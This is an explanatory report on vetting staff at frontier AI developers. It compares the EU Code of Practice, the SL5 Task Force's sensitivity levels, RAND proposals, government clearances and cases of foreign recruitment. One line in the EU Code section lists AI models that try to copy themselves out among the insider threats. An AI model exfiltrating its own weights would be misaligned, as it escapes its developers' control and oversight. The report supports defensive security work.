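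Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by late May, so the wording on insiders in version 2.2 reflects what the company claimed in 2025, not its current commitments. The rewritten policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed goals, including security goals, and Risk Reports on its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objected that under the new policy Anthropic mostly promises to make a good argument for safety and judges that argument itself.

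The roadmap allows Anthropic to replace a goal as circumstances change. Outsiders see only a redacted version, so they cannot fully judge the company's progress. All full-time employees receive the complete version, which helps them hold the company to its goals, but an infiltrator on the staff could also read the details that Anthropic withholds from outside attackers.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

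Google has the longest experience of the five with spies and disloyal staff. A jury still convicted an engineer in January 2026 of stealing Google's AI secrets, but one theft does not show how many others its security staff prevented. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, uses RAND's scale to recommend stronger security for more dangerous models. The framework covers security as a whole and gives little indication of how the company investigates individual researchers. The European code, which Google has signed, is more specific on this point.

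Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so vetting matters only for those it keeps closed. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk and restrict access to a small number of experts. This would reduce the number of people it had to trust, but it would still need a way to choose them.

In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI claimed its security was enough to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. That claim doesn't cover an insider working for a foreign government. xAI also sued an engineer who left for OpenAI and accused him of taking confidential information, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. In such a case, promptly cancelling accounts and checking recent downloads would be more useful than another criminal records search.

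Outside estimates of the whole industry are informal. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart judged that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Some advanced ones were starting on parts of SL4, and others were far behind. She also said that researchers still sometimes stored weights on their own hardware, including laptops. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put leading developers at roughly SL3, which is not meant to stop an insider working for a foreign state. Neither estimate comes from an audit or covers staff vetting separately.

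### The background checks in the EU Code

The most explicit public commitment to vet staff with access to weights is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025). The chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, provides for "background checks on employees and contractors" who "have or might reasonably obtain read or write access" to a model's unreleased weights or to the systems that manage this access. The checks would therefore cover an administrator who can change permissions but never works on AI. The wording resembles the American rule on dangerous pathogens, which covers anyone able to gain possession of them.

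The Code defines insider threats broadly. Its examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated a company, and AI models that try to copy themselves out. The definition also covers accidental leaks. A developer must include insiders among the attackers its security is meant to stop.

Other provisions support the background checks. Developers must:

- train staff to recognize and report insider threats;
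- limit how many people can reach the weights through software without special protections;
- recheck at least every six months which people and programs have permission to reach the weights;
- test their defences against insiders with "periodic personnel integrity testing".

The Code does not define the last phrase, so two developers could run very different programs and both claim to comply. One might send employees a fake request for confidential files and see who reports it, while the other might interview them about their finances.

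The Code is equally vague about the background checks. It doesn't specify which records a developer must examine or when to repeat the check. It gives no grounds for refusing someone and no right of appeal. An employer that confirmed a new engineer's identity and looked for a criminal record could plausibly claim to have complied. The stated purpose is to protect weights from people "attempting to gain work-related access", which suggests a check before access begins. The regular review of permissions would identify an employee who had changed jobs and no longer needed the weights, but it would not reveal a new debt or grievance.

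A developer may also replace the background checks with another measure that achieves the same purpose, but it must justify the choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The AI Office can learn more than the public because the developer may remove sensitive details from the summary it publishes. The security commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, which makes sense because a thief could download the better one.

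Signing the EU's AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Companies that follow it can use it to show that they meet the security duties in the AI Act, and others must show this in another way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the provisions on background checks. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (The Star, 2025) quotes a statement in which the company called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign any of the Code and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025), but it must still comply with the Act.

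### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", so it has to address insiders. But the law does not require background checks, and a developer could meet this requirement by explaining its access controls.

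The law could still make a developer's voluntary vetting promises enforceable. For example, if a developer's published framework said the company rechecked everyone with weights access each year, and the company failed to do so, the state could seek a civil penalty. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises general.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After signing it, the state amended it to closely follow California's approach, which relies on published frameworks and reports of serious incidents instead of detailed rules on staff. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, whose requirements can't be inferred from the California and New York laws.

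### Developers beside the older programs

The table compares the EU Code, which four of the five developers have accepted at least in part, with the older American programs. The nuclear column describes the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program. Private nuclear power plants, where the employer decides who gets access under federal rules, are a closer parallel to AI developers. No comparable American rules apply to AI developers, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers federal help with vetting.

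| | AI developers under the EU Code | Select agents | Nuclear weapons work | Security clearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Voluntary, as one way to meet the AI Act's security duties | Federal law requires approval for everyone with access | Federal regulations require certification for listed jobs | Federal rules require a clearance for classified information |
| Who investigates | The developer, or a firm it hires | The FBI, and the laboratory for Tier 1 agents | The supervisor, a physician, a psychologist and security staff | Usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
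| Who decides | The developer | HHS or the Department of Agriculture, and the laboratory on suitability for Tier 1 | The site's senior federal manager or a designated official | A government adjudicator |
| What they examine | A "background check" with no specified contents | Government records, mainly against nine statutory bars, and suitability for Tier 1 | Behaviour, health, drug and alcohol use, and the security file | Conduct, finances, foreign ties and the other matters in thirteen guidelines |
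| How often they repeat it | No interval for background checks; permissions reviewed at least every six months | At least every three years, with continuing monitoring for Tier 1 | Every 12 months, with random drug and alcohol tests | Continuous record checks and a new questionnaire every five years |
| Right of appeal | None in the Code | Written appeal to the HHS Secretary within 180 days | Reconsideration, or a hearing before an administrative judge | For contractors, a hearing before an administrative judge and then an appeal board |

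## Proposals to grade vetting by access

The background check in the EU Code doesn't vary with the job. An engineer who can read one model through a monitored tool and an administrator who can copy every model could receive the same check. Several recent proposals would instead base the depth of a check on how much harm a person could do. The most detailed is the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, which sorts every job at an AI developer into five sensitivity levels.

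Thorough investigations are too expensive and intrusive to use on everyone. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, and a full investigation with interviews takes 30 hours. Investigating all of them would take 60,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 30 full-time investigators for a year. Investigating only the 100 people who work directly with weights would take 3,000 hours, which two investigators could do in a year. The other 1,900 would keep more privacy, and the company would hold fewer files that a foreign recruiter might want to steal.

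Under a graded scheme, the company grades each job by what someone in it could steal, alter or destroy. Managers make that assessment, and anyone who takes the job goes through the check for its level. The US government sets the level of investigation for its own posts in much the same way.

Managers can grade jobs correctly only if they know what each person can access. Seniority is a poor guide, because a junior infrastructure administrator may be able to copy files that the head of research cannot open. The grades also become outdated as people gain permissions, so the draft standard calls for developers to review them every year and whenever a job changes significantly.

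### The five sensitivity levels

The task force has a working group on personnel security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Version 0.1 of the standard, dated March 2026, lists security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic among its contributors but says they do not necessarily endorse all of it. No developer has to follow the standard.

Thiergart and colleagues call the levels the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs". SenL-1 covers baseline corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of weights. The standard leaves the full definitions to a companion document, the SenL Framework, but sets out how the main requirements increase:

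| Level | Screening | Obligations added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | None |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, plus verified interviews with the person and their referees | Acknowledge the two-person rule and give notice of travel |
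| SenL-5 | Disclosure form and verified interviews | Follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire for government clearances. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Everyone fills in the form, even at SenL-1, which is hard to reconcile with grading vetting by access. The federal government has traditionally had staff in low-risk jobs fill in a much shorter form. A developer that collected details of its whole staff's debts, relatives and past drug use would also build the kind of archive that hackers stole from the Office of Personnel Management. It could avoid this by giving staff at the lower levels a shorter form.

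Companies would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and more often at each higher level, up to every 13 months at SenL-5. The interval differs by only five months between the lowest and highest levels. If a problem arises at a random time and only the next screening can reveal it, it will go unnoticed for an average of nine months at SenL-1 and six and a half at SenL-5. Screening every six months, as RAND recommended in 2024 for people who can access weights, would cut the average to three months.

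Monitoring between screenings differs more between levels. At the two lowest levels, the company periodically checks criminal records and audits accounts, while at SenL-5 it intensively monitors what people do on the most closely restricted systems. A worrying event at any level, or a move to a job with a higher level, can prompt an early rescreening.

Security, legal and human resources staff would share information in a single insider threat program, because each department usually sees only part of the problem. Human resources may know that an engineer has filed three angry complaints, and the security team may know that the same engineer has started downloading files at night. Either fact alone probably has an innocent explanation, but if they look serious enough together, the company can suspend the engineer's access while it investigates.

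But employees who know that the security team reads their complaints may stop complaining. The company would then lose a warning sign, and staff would lose a way to resolve grievances. The US government guidance that the task force based its standard on acknowledges that using personnel records this way raises significant privacy concerns.

### Two-person approval and escorts

The standard requires two people to authorize critical operations on the protected models, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues justify the rule partly by arguing that private vetting has limits against sophisticated adversaries. They recommend enforcing the rule with technology, for example by splitting an encryption key so that neither person can use it alone.

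The second approver does not have to be at SenL-5, so one of the two may have passed a shallower check. Because a custodian takes part in every such operation, a foreign intelligence service needs to identify and study just five people if a developer has only five custodians. Having so few also makes it hard to rotate the pairs. The developer needs enough custodians to cover nights and holidays, or staff will look for ways around the rule in an emergency.

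The standard sets even stricter rules for physical access. It calls for hardened "Red Zones", built like the rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. The zones have no wireless devices, shielding against leaked radio signals, and interlocking doors that stop one person from slipping in behind another. Two authorized people must be present at all times. People at SenL-5 may enter unescorted, but everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting repair workers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs everything they do.

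This rule could undermine the grading. Every computer with a network connection to protected information, which includes research secrets as well as weights, must be inside a Red Zone, even in remote offices. A researcher who never touches the weights may therefore have to work in a Red Zone every day. A developer with 200 such researchers could raise them all to SenL-5, which would make the top level common. Or it could assign dozens of SenL-5 staff to escort them, but the escorts would soon stop paying attention.

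The rule would be easier to follow at a developer close to fully automating its AI research, the main case the task force has in mind, because fewer people might then need to work inside. A developer that still relies on large research teams would probably need an intermediate level whose holders can work unescorted in some rooms but not in those that house the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access while vetting is pending, as long as the company adds compensating controls, which the SenL Framework specifies. A cautious developer might let a new researcher work on an older model whose weights are already public, or run approved code on a current model without being able to copy its weights. Provisional access makes little sense for a new custodian, because the job is to be trusted with the weights.

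### Three jobs on the scale

A product engineer who builds the company's chat application, for example, sends text to the model through much the same interface as a customer and has no access to the weights. This job is probably SenL-1 or SenL-2, so the engineer fills in the disclosure form, signs a confidentiality agreement and goes through baseline or slightly deeper checks. If the engineer later joins the team that loads models onto servers, the company must screen them again for the higher level before giving them the new permissions.

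Interpretability researchers are harder to classify by access. Their work requires direct access to the weights, so their code has to run in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated system inside a Red Zone. Because nobody may write and run code interactively there, researchers write their code elsewhere, and the company tests and cryptographically signs it before it can run.

SenL-4 seems the best fit for this researcher. Investigators would interview the researcher and people who know them, and the researcher would have to report foreign contacts and give notice of travel. If the company built a tool that answered questions about a model without exposing its weights, SenL-3 might be enough. Good access controls can therefore spare people a more intrusive check, but they also slow the work down. Interpretability researchers tend to revise their code after seeing each result, and each change would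 need new testing.

The weights custodian clearly belongs at SenL-5. If a team needs to move a new model to another building and the files exceed the enclave's limit on outgoing data, the custodian and a second person authorize the transfer, and the files travel on encrypted physical media. The custodian repeats the full screening 13 months after the last one, works under close monitoring, and remains under some restrictions after leaving the company. Few people would enjoy this job, so a developer might have to pay well for it or rotate staff through it.

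### Research secrets and the limits of grading by weights

The vetting levels depend on a job's access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. This could underrate the risk from a researcher who has no access to the weights but knows how the company trained them. The task force counts research and software among the assets to protect, but a company can identify who has access to a file much more easily than who understands the research.

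A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), addresses this problem. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. According to the report, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learned the latest methods could save years of work.

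These insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and limits on outgoing data can't stop an employee from revealing a remembered one in conversation. The experts RAND consulted rated human intelligence operations, and exploiting weaknesses in a developer's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for adversaries at every skill level.

The report sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of adversary as SL1 to SL5. ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal data classification and an insider threat program, and RAND thinks developers could probably achieve it while still operating as recognizable companies. ISL4 and ISL5 include vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel and communications. RAND warns that these measures would probably change how a developer works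 and might require government help.

A developer can choose different security levels for weights and insights. In RAND's example, a company that thinks its weights are the more likely target protects them at level 4 and its insights at only level 2. A researcher who knows the methods but cannot access the weights would then face lighter vetting than an administrator who can copy the weight files but doesn't understand them. This is reasonable if the company is right about which a thief would target.

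For insights, RAND mainly recommends compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that few people know the whole method. OpenAI's "tenting" system is similar. Compartments reduce the number of people who need the deepest checks, but researchers in different compartments can't easily help one another or notice that two teams have made the same mistake. RAND expects this conflict between security and productivity to be greater for insights than for weights, because protecting weights stored on a server restricts much less of the staff's daily work.

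The two approaches would work best together. The SenL scale suits administrators, custodians and anyone else whose power comes from computer permissions. For senior researchers, a developer would also have to consider what they know, because it can't withdraw that knowledge if they fail a check.

### Nevo's national sprint

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's original study of model weights, would involve the government earlier than the task force does. In the proposal IFP published, he argues that developers will not invest enough in security on their own, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and compete with rivals who may spend less. He wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 over two to three years, so that they are ready if the country needs them.

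Nevo asks two federal agencies to design the screening for staff with access to sensitive systems: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and public bodies defend their networks, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which investigates applicants for clearances. The agencies would have to balance security against the speed of hiring. Nevo accepts that the proposal may require legal changes, including exceptions to employment law, and cites the nuclear power rules as a precedent.

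However, Congress and a specialized regulator built the nuclear system over decades, and AI has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. CISA and DCSA could publish a good screening procedure without any power to check whether developers follow it.

Nevo treats staff as possible victims as well as possible threats. He proposes clear procedures for employees to contact the government when they notice something suspicious or receive a threat, and possibly special protection for the few people who could undermine an important system on their own. A loyal engineer who has passed every check might still copy the weights if someone threatens their family. A phone number that brings help quickly could then be more useful than another interview about the engineer's finances.

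He also wants faster security clearances for key people in the industry so that they can receive classified warnings about foreign attacks. A head of security who can read such a warning can act on it without the whole research staff holding clearances.

The ideas have some support beyond their authors. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked possible security projects. They placed vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the ten most cost-effective projects but not among the ten most important, and ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important. Nevo was a senior author of *AI Security Priorities* and both RAND reports, and the SL5 Task Force took its goal from RAND's scale. Because of these links, agreement among the proposals is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would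 be.

### Whether private vetting can be enough

Thiergart and colleagues list among their main uncertainties whether private vetting of staff can suffice for SL5 or whether the government must take part. They suspect that companies may need the government's help. Most of the debate over clearances for AI staff is about this question.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that leading AI laboratories were nowhere near secure enough against China. He wrote that adequate protection would eventually require extreme vetting, security clearances, constant monitoring and work in secure rooms, and he doubted that a private company could do this without the government.

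The best argument for clearances is that governments can check information that companies lack. A company's investigator can confirm a degree and call a former supervisor, but has no good way to discover that a foreign intelligence service paid for the degree or that the "supervisor" works for it. A government may have learned this from an informant or an intercepted message. A well-prepared infiltrator may still pass, because government files contain only what agencies have discovered. But a company without access to those files would miss even an infiltrator the agencies knew about.

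The government also has more legal power than a private employer. A false answer on the official SF-86 is a federal crime, while one on the private version would normally lead only to rejection or dismissal. Federal investigators have routine access to criminal records that most employers can see only in part, if at all. A foreign intelligence service trying to place someone in a company would therefore run more risk under the official process.

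Supporters also point out that no company's security department can match the state operations that SL5 is meant to withstand. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that foreign agents are difficult to catch and that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk. This is true of government vetting too, so a clearance would make the two-person rule and the limits on outgoing data more effective but could not replace them.

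### Delay, citizenship and political pressure

Opponents' first objection is the time a clearance takes. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average, so a developer that applied immediately would miss the target by about two months, even if no case took longer than average. To meet it, the developer would have to apply long before it was sure it needed the clearances, or persuade the government to process its staff ahead of others.

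Clearances would also exclude non-US citizens, apart from the narrow exception for individual specialists. Under a private scheme, a developer can consider a permanent resident who has worked at the company for ten years without trouble. It still has to check the person's earlier life, which may be difficult if the records are in a country that doesn't share them. The task force lists equivalent screening for non-citizens and for offices abroad as an open question. A developer may trust some foreign staff on less evidence than it has for Americans, or refuse them because it can't get their records.

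The most serious objection is that clearances would give the government power over companies and their employees. Because of the *Egan* decision, courts rarely examine whether an official was right to withdraw a clearance. If work on the most capable models required a clearance, an official could end a researcher's career in the field by withdrawing it, and a judge would be unlikely to reverse the withdrawal.

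Governments have used the power to withdraw clearances against critics. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and the charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Secretary voided the decision in 2022, long after Oppenheimer's death. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had rejected claims that the 2020 election was rigged. Trump also ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of other people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. An AI company whose staff all needed clearances would be much more vulnerable to such an order than one where only a few staff needed them for government contracts.

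The Trump administration has already used contracts to pressure AI companies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum names no company, but according to Breaking Defense, a defence news site, the administration alleges that Anthropic tried to restrict how the government uses its AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum is widely seen as a response to a legal battle involving the Pentagon.

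A company that loses a government contract can continue to train models, but if the government could also withdraw clearances from the company's engineers, it could stop the training. Supporters of clearances would need to propose legal protections against this, such as an appeal to someone outside the agency and a ban on refusing access because of a person's opinions or an employer's policies.

Private vetting carries a similar danger on a smaller scale. A developer could lower the sensitivity level of an employee who had criticized its safety practices and call it a security decision. The employee might be able to sue, which *Egan* usually prevents, and could look for work at a competitor. But losing access to the models may leave the employee unable to gather evidence for the complaint. A developer could reduce the danger by letting its board or an outside reviewer hear such cases.

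### Federal help short of a clearance

The government could help without issuing clearances to a whole company. Thiergart and colleagues mention classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legal authority. Classified contracts would leave out anyone who works only on commercial models.

Sharing information between intelligence agencies and developers could cover more people. An agency that recognizes an applicant's name and warns the developer probably cannot explain how it knows, so the developer has to refuse the applicant on grounds it may not fully understand and cannot disclose. If the warning concerns a different person with the same name, the applicant has no way to correct it. The developer also needs someone with a clearance to receive the warning, which is another reason for Nevo's proposal to clear key people faster.

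New legislation could solve some of these problems. Congress has already authorized the FBI to check people who handle select agents and to provide criminal records for nuclear plant workers. A similar law for model weights could define who needs a check, what the government may tell the employer and how an applicant can appeal. Passing one would take longer than arranging a voluntary partnership, but employees would have clearer rights.

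The June 2026 memorandum offers companies voluntary help. It directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", along with sharing threat intelligence, staging joint mock attacks and improving data-centre security.

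The memorandum does not define the assistance. An agency could advise a developer on interview questions, train the developer's investigators, or compare a list of names with intelligence files. The last would be the most valuable and most sensitive. The memorandum requires agencies to act within existing law and available funds. It creates no new right to government records and gives employees no right to know whether an agency has checked their names.

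Agencies had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to develop these partnerships. The memorandum does not require them to publish the agreements or name the companies. Some secrecy is sensible, since a foreign intelligence service would want to know which developers receive help. But employees can't judge whether the arrangement is fair unless the company tells them that it exists and how to challenge a mistake.

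Most objections to government vetting weaken as fewer people are vetted. A federal check on 30 custodians would add little to DCSA's caseload, affect few foreign researchers and give an official less power over the company than a check on its entire research staff. Private vetting is also least convincing for these custodians, because a foreign state would gain the most by recruiting them. The case for federal help is therefore strongest at SenL-5, while a company can probably manage the lower levels itself. That division works only if SenL-5 stays small, which the task force's current rule on Red Zones would make difficult.

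## Screening for pressure from foreign states

A foreign state that wants help from someone with weights access has several ways to get it. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, cites the chief executive of Strider, a company that sells intelligence on such threats, who thinks states target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries. The main methods are old, and recruiters often combine them:

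- Payment can begin with a small fee for something harmless, such as a consultant's report on public research, and grow once the person has hidden the money from an employer.
- Job offers may appeal to scientists more than cash. A letter from two US senators, published in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), describes Chinese state-sponsored programs that offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space to researchers who bring knowledge home. Many scientists join such programs lawfully, so the more worrying sign is a post that someone conceals.
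- Appeals to loyalty may invoke a home country, a religion or a political cause.
- Threats to relatives work on people who have no wish to help and nothing to hide.
- Blackmail requires a secret, such as an affair, a debt or a crime.
- A false identity lets a state's own worker take the job in place of a recruit.

Foreign states may target even the most senior staff. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The reports concern a suspected attempt to get close to him, not proven blackmail or theft.

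### The Saudi recruits at Twitter

Saudi Arabia's recruitment of a Twitter employee in 2014 and 2015 is one of the best-documented at an American technology company. Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. An aide to Mohammed bin Salman, later the Saudi crown prince, gave him a luxury watch and sent at least $200,000 through a relative's bank account in Lebanon. Abouammo looked up private details of accounts that criticized the Saudi government. In August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes.

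Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer who helped keep Twitter running. US prosecutors allege that the same aide's associates recruited him in 2015, and that over about six months he accessed the data of more than 6,000 accounts, although his job gave him no reason to. They say he hoped for a secure position in return. Twitter confronted and suspended him that December. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has not stood trial.

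A ban on Saudi staff would have excluded Alzabarah but not Abouammo, whose work required contact with Saudi officials. A technical control requiring staff to record a reason before accessing a private account would have hindered both men. Alzabarah's job closely resembled that of an AI developer's infrastructure administrator.

### North Korean workers under false names

North Korean IT workers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented names, mainly to earn wages for their government. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, kept company laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. Her scheme used 68 stolen identities, affected 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

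The security company KnowBe4 disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean IT worker as a software engineer for its internal AI team. Its staff had interviewed him four times by video, and a background check had found no problem because he was using a real American's stolen identity. He had altered a stock photograph with AI to match his face. The company caught him when the laptop it had sent him began loading malicious software, and it reported no loss of data.

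The workers are interested in wages, but they can still harm their employers. In June 2025 the Justice Department alleged that one such scheme had let someone overseas access export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some workers have also copied their employers' code and demanded payment to keep it private.

Questions about relatives and travel cannot catch an applicant who is impersonating someone else. The most useful precautions are to meet the applicant in person, compare their face and fingerprints with their documents, and hand over the laptop at the office. A developer that allows direct access to weights only inside its own buildings makes remote impersonation much harder. It would still have to guard against remote staff who can change permissions or read valuable code.

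### What Chinese law requires

People who argue for excluding Chinese citizens often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request this help. Article 10 lets the agencies work abroad when necessary, and Article 8 requires them to respect human rights and protect lawful interests.

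The law's text does not settle whether an engineer in California must obey such a request. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling argued in 2019 that the law may apply to Chinese citizens living abroad, because it contains no explicit geographic limit. In a 2018 declaration for the telecommunications company Huawei, lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun said the law did not reach Huawei's foreign subsidiaries or let the state order the company to plant secret access in its equipment. Their declaration was about companies, and Huawei had an obvious interest in its conclusions.

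Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, criticized the declaration in 2019. He argued that what the Chinese authorities can do in practice matters more than the wording, because courts there are unlikely to stop them.

Clarke's point matters most for vetting. An American court would not enforce a Chinese intelligence request against an engineer in San Francisco, but Chinese officers could still pressure the engineer by visiting their parents in China. States can do this without a similar statute. Iran, for example, has questioned and detained relatives of journalists who work for BBC Persian in London. The Chinese law makes refusal riskier for people within China's reach, but it is not evidence that a particular researcher has received a request or would agree to one.

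### Two tests of individual ties

An employer can ask which of a person's connections a foreign state could exploit, not only which passport the person holds. SEAD 4, which sets the US government's criteria for security clearances, takes this approach in Guideline B, on foreign influence. The careers article *Understanding Guideline B* explains that the guideline covers divided allegiance and, separately, circumstances in which somebody could manipulate the person.

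Having a foreign relative does not by itself count against a clearance applicant. FEDCAS (2019), a service for clearance applicants, explains that the connection must involve a potential conflict of interest or create a "heightened" risk. That risk may come from the relative's position or the applicant's susceptibility, and the country need not be hostile to the United States. Adjudicators then consider whether the applicant is likely to have to choose between the relative and American interests, and how deep the applicant's ties to the United States are.

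People with family in dangerous places can pass vetting. Braden Murphy (2017), an administrative judge for the Department of Defense, granted an applicant access to sensitive information despite her family connections to Afghanistan. The case concerned a position of public trust, not a security clearance, but the judge applied the same guideline used for clearances.

Another test comes from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting weapons and related technical information. For years, foreign companies that received this material had to account for employees from third countries, a requirement that conflicted with local privacy and discrimination laws. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) introduced another way to comply.

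Under section 126.18, a foreign company can rely on its own government's security clearances or screen staff for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. According to eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, these contacts include:

- regular travel to the country;
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals;
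- business relationships with people from the country;
- a home there, or a salary or other continuing payment from it;
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it;
- any other conduct that suggests the person may pass the material on.

Employees must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the State Department on request.

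Under section 126.18, nationality alone does not prohibit access, but substantive contacts with people from certain countries, including China, create a presumption of risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. The section also offers a route based entirely on nationality, for employees who are citizens only of NATO or EU members or a few other allies. A company uses the contacts test when its own country's laws prevent it from taking that route. An American AI developer can borrow the contacts test, but section 126.18 does not govern its staff.

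### A researcher with parents in China

Mei is a hypothetical interpretability researcher, a 32-year-old Chinese citizen on a US work visa. She has lived in California for nine years and has an American husband and a young son. Her parents live in Chengdu. Her father receives a pension from a state-owned railway, and her mother gives piano lessons.

Mei isn't eligible for a clearance, but her employer could use the government's criteria for its own decision. The table compares that approach with the substantive-contacts test.

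| Fact about Mei | Foreign-influence guideline | Substantive-contacts test |
|---|---|---|
| She calls her parents twice a week | They are close enough for a state to use them against her | Continuing contact with nationals of a restricted country |
| She spends two weeks in Chengdu every year | Officials could approach or detain her there | Regular travel |
| She owns a third of her parents' flat, worth about $50,000 | The state could seize it, but the amount is small beside her US salary | It could count as a residence if she maintains it as one |
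| Her father depends on a state pension | The state has a hold over him, though he has no government or military role | The payments do not go to her |
| A Shanghai university offered her a paid visiting post, which she declined and reported | This is good evidence that she would report another approach | She has no salary or business relationship from the offer |
| Her husband, son and career are in California | These ties may lead her to resist pressure | The listed contacts do not include ties to the United States |

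Read strictly, the substantive-contacts test would require Mei's employer to presume that she is a risk because of her calls and visits. The employer could not override that presumption on its own, even given her record of honesty. Akin Gump, a law firm, listed much the same factors when the test was new, including personal contacts and financial connections. Nearly everyone who recently left China has friends or relatives there, so the test could exclude almost all of them even though nationality is not formally a factor.

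The foreign-influence guideline allows more judgement. A cautious adjudicator would probably keep Mei out of a custodian's job, since the government resolves doubts against the applicant and the Chinese state could easily put pressure on her parents. There is a much stronger case for letting her run approved code on an isolated system from which she cannot copy the weights. An employer that used the test in section 126.18 could reach the same result if it dropped the presumption and treated each contact as a reason to ask more questions.

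Neither test would have worked perfectly at Twitter. Saudi Arabia is not on the ITAR list of restricted countries, so the contacts test would not have covered ties to it. The guideline would have allowed an adjudicator to consider those ties, but Abouammo's Saudi contacts were a normal part of his work.

### Reducing the pressure without refusing the person

None of these facts suggests that Mei wants to help the Chinese government. She may have left China because she opposes the government, which could put her parents in greater danger. A colleague with no relatives abroad may be much more willing to sell the weights. An employer should record foreign ties, which indicate how easily a state could put pressure on someone, separately from evidence of dishonesty or hostility. Otherwise, colleagues may begin to treat Mei as a suspect because of her parents.

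Mei's access determines what a recruiter could gain by threatening her parents. If her tools don't let her copy the weights and every transfer needs two approvals, she can't hand them over alone. These limits protect her as well as the company, provided the recruiter knows or suspects that she can't get around them.

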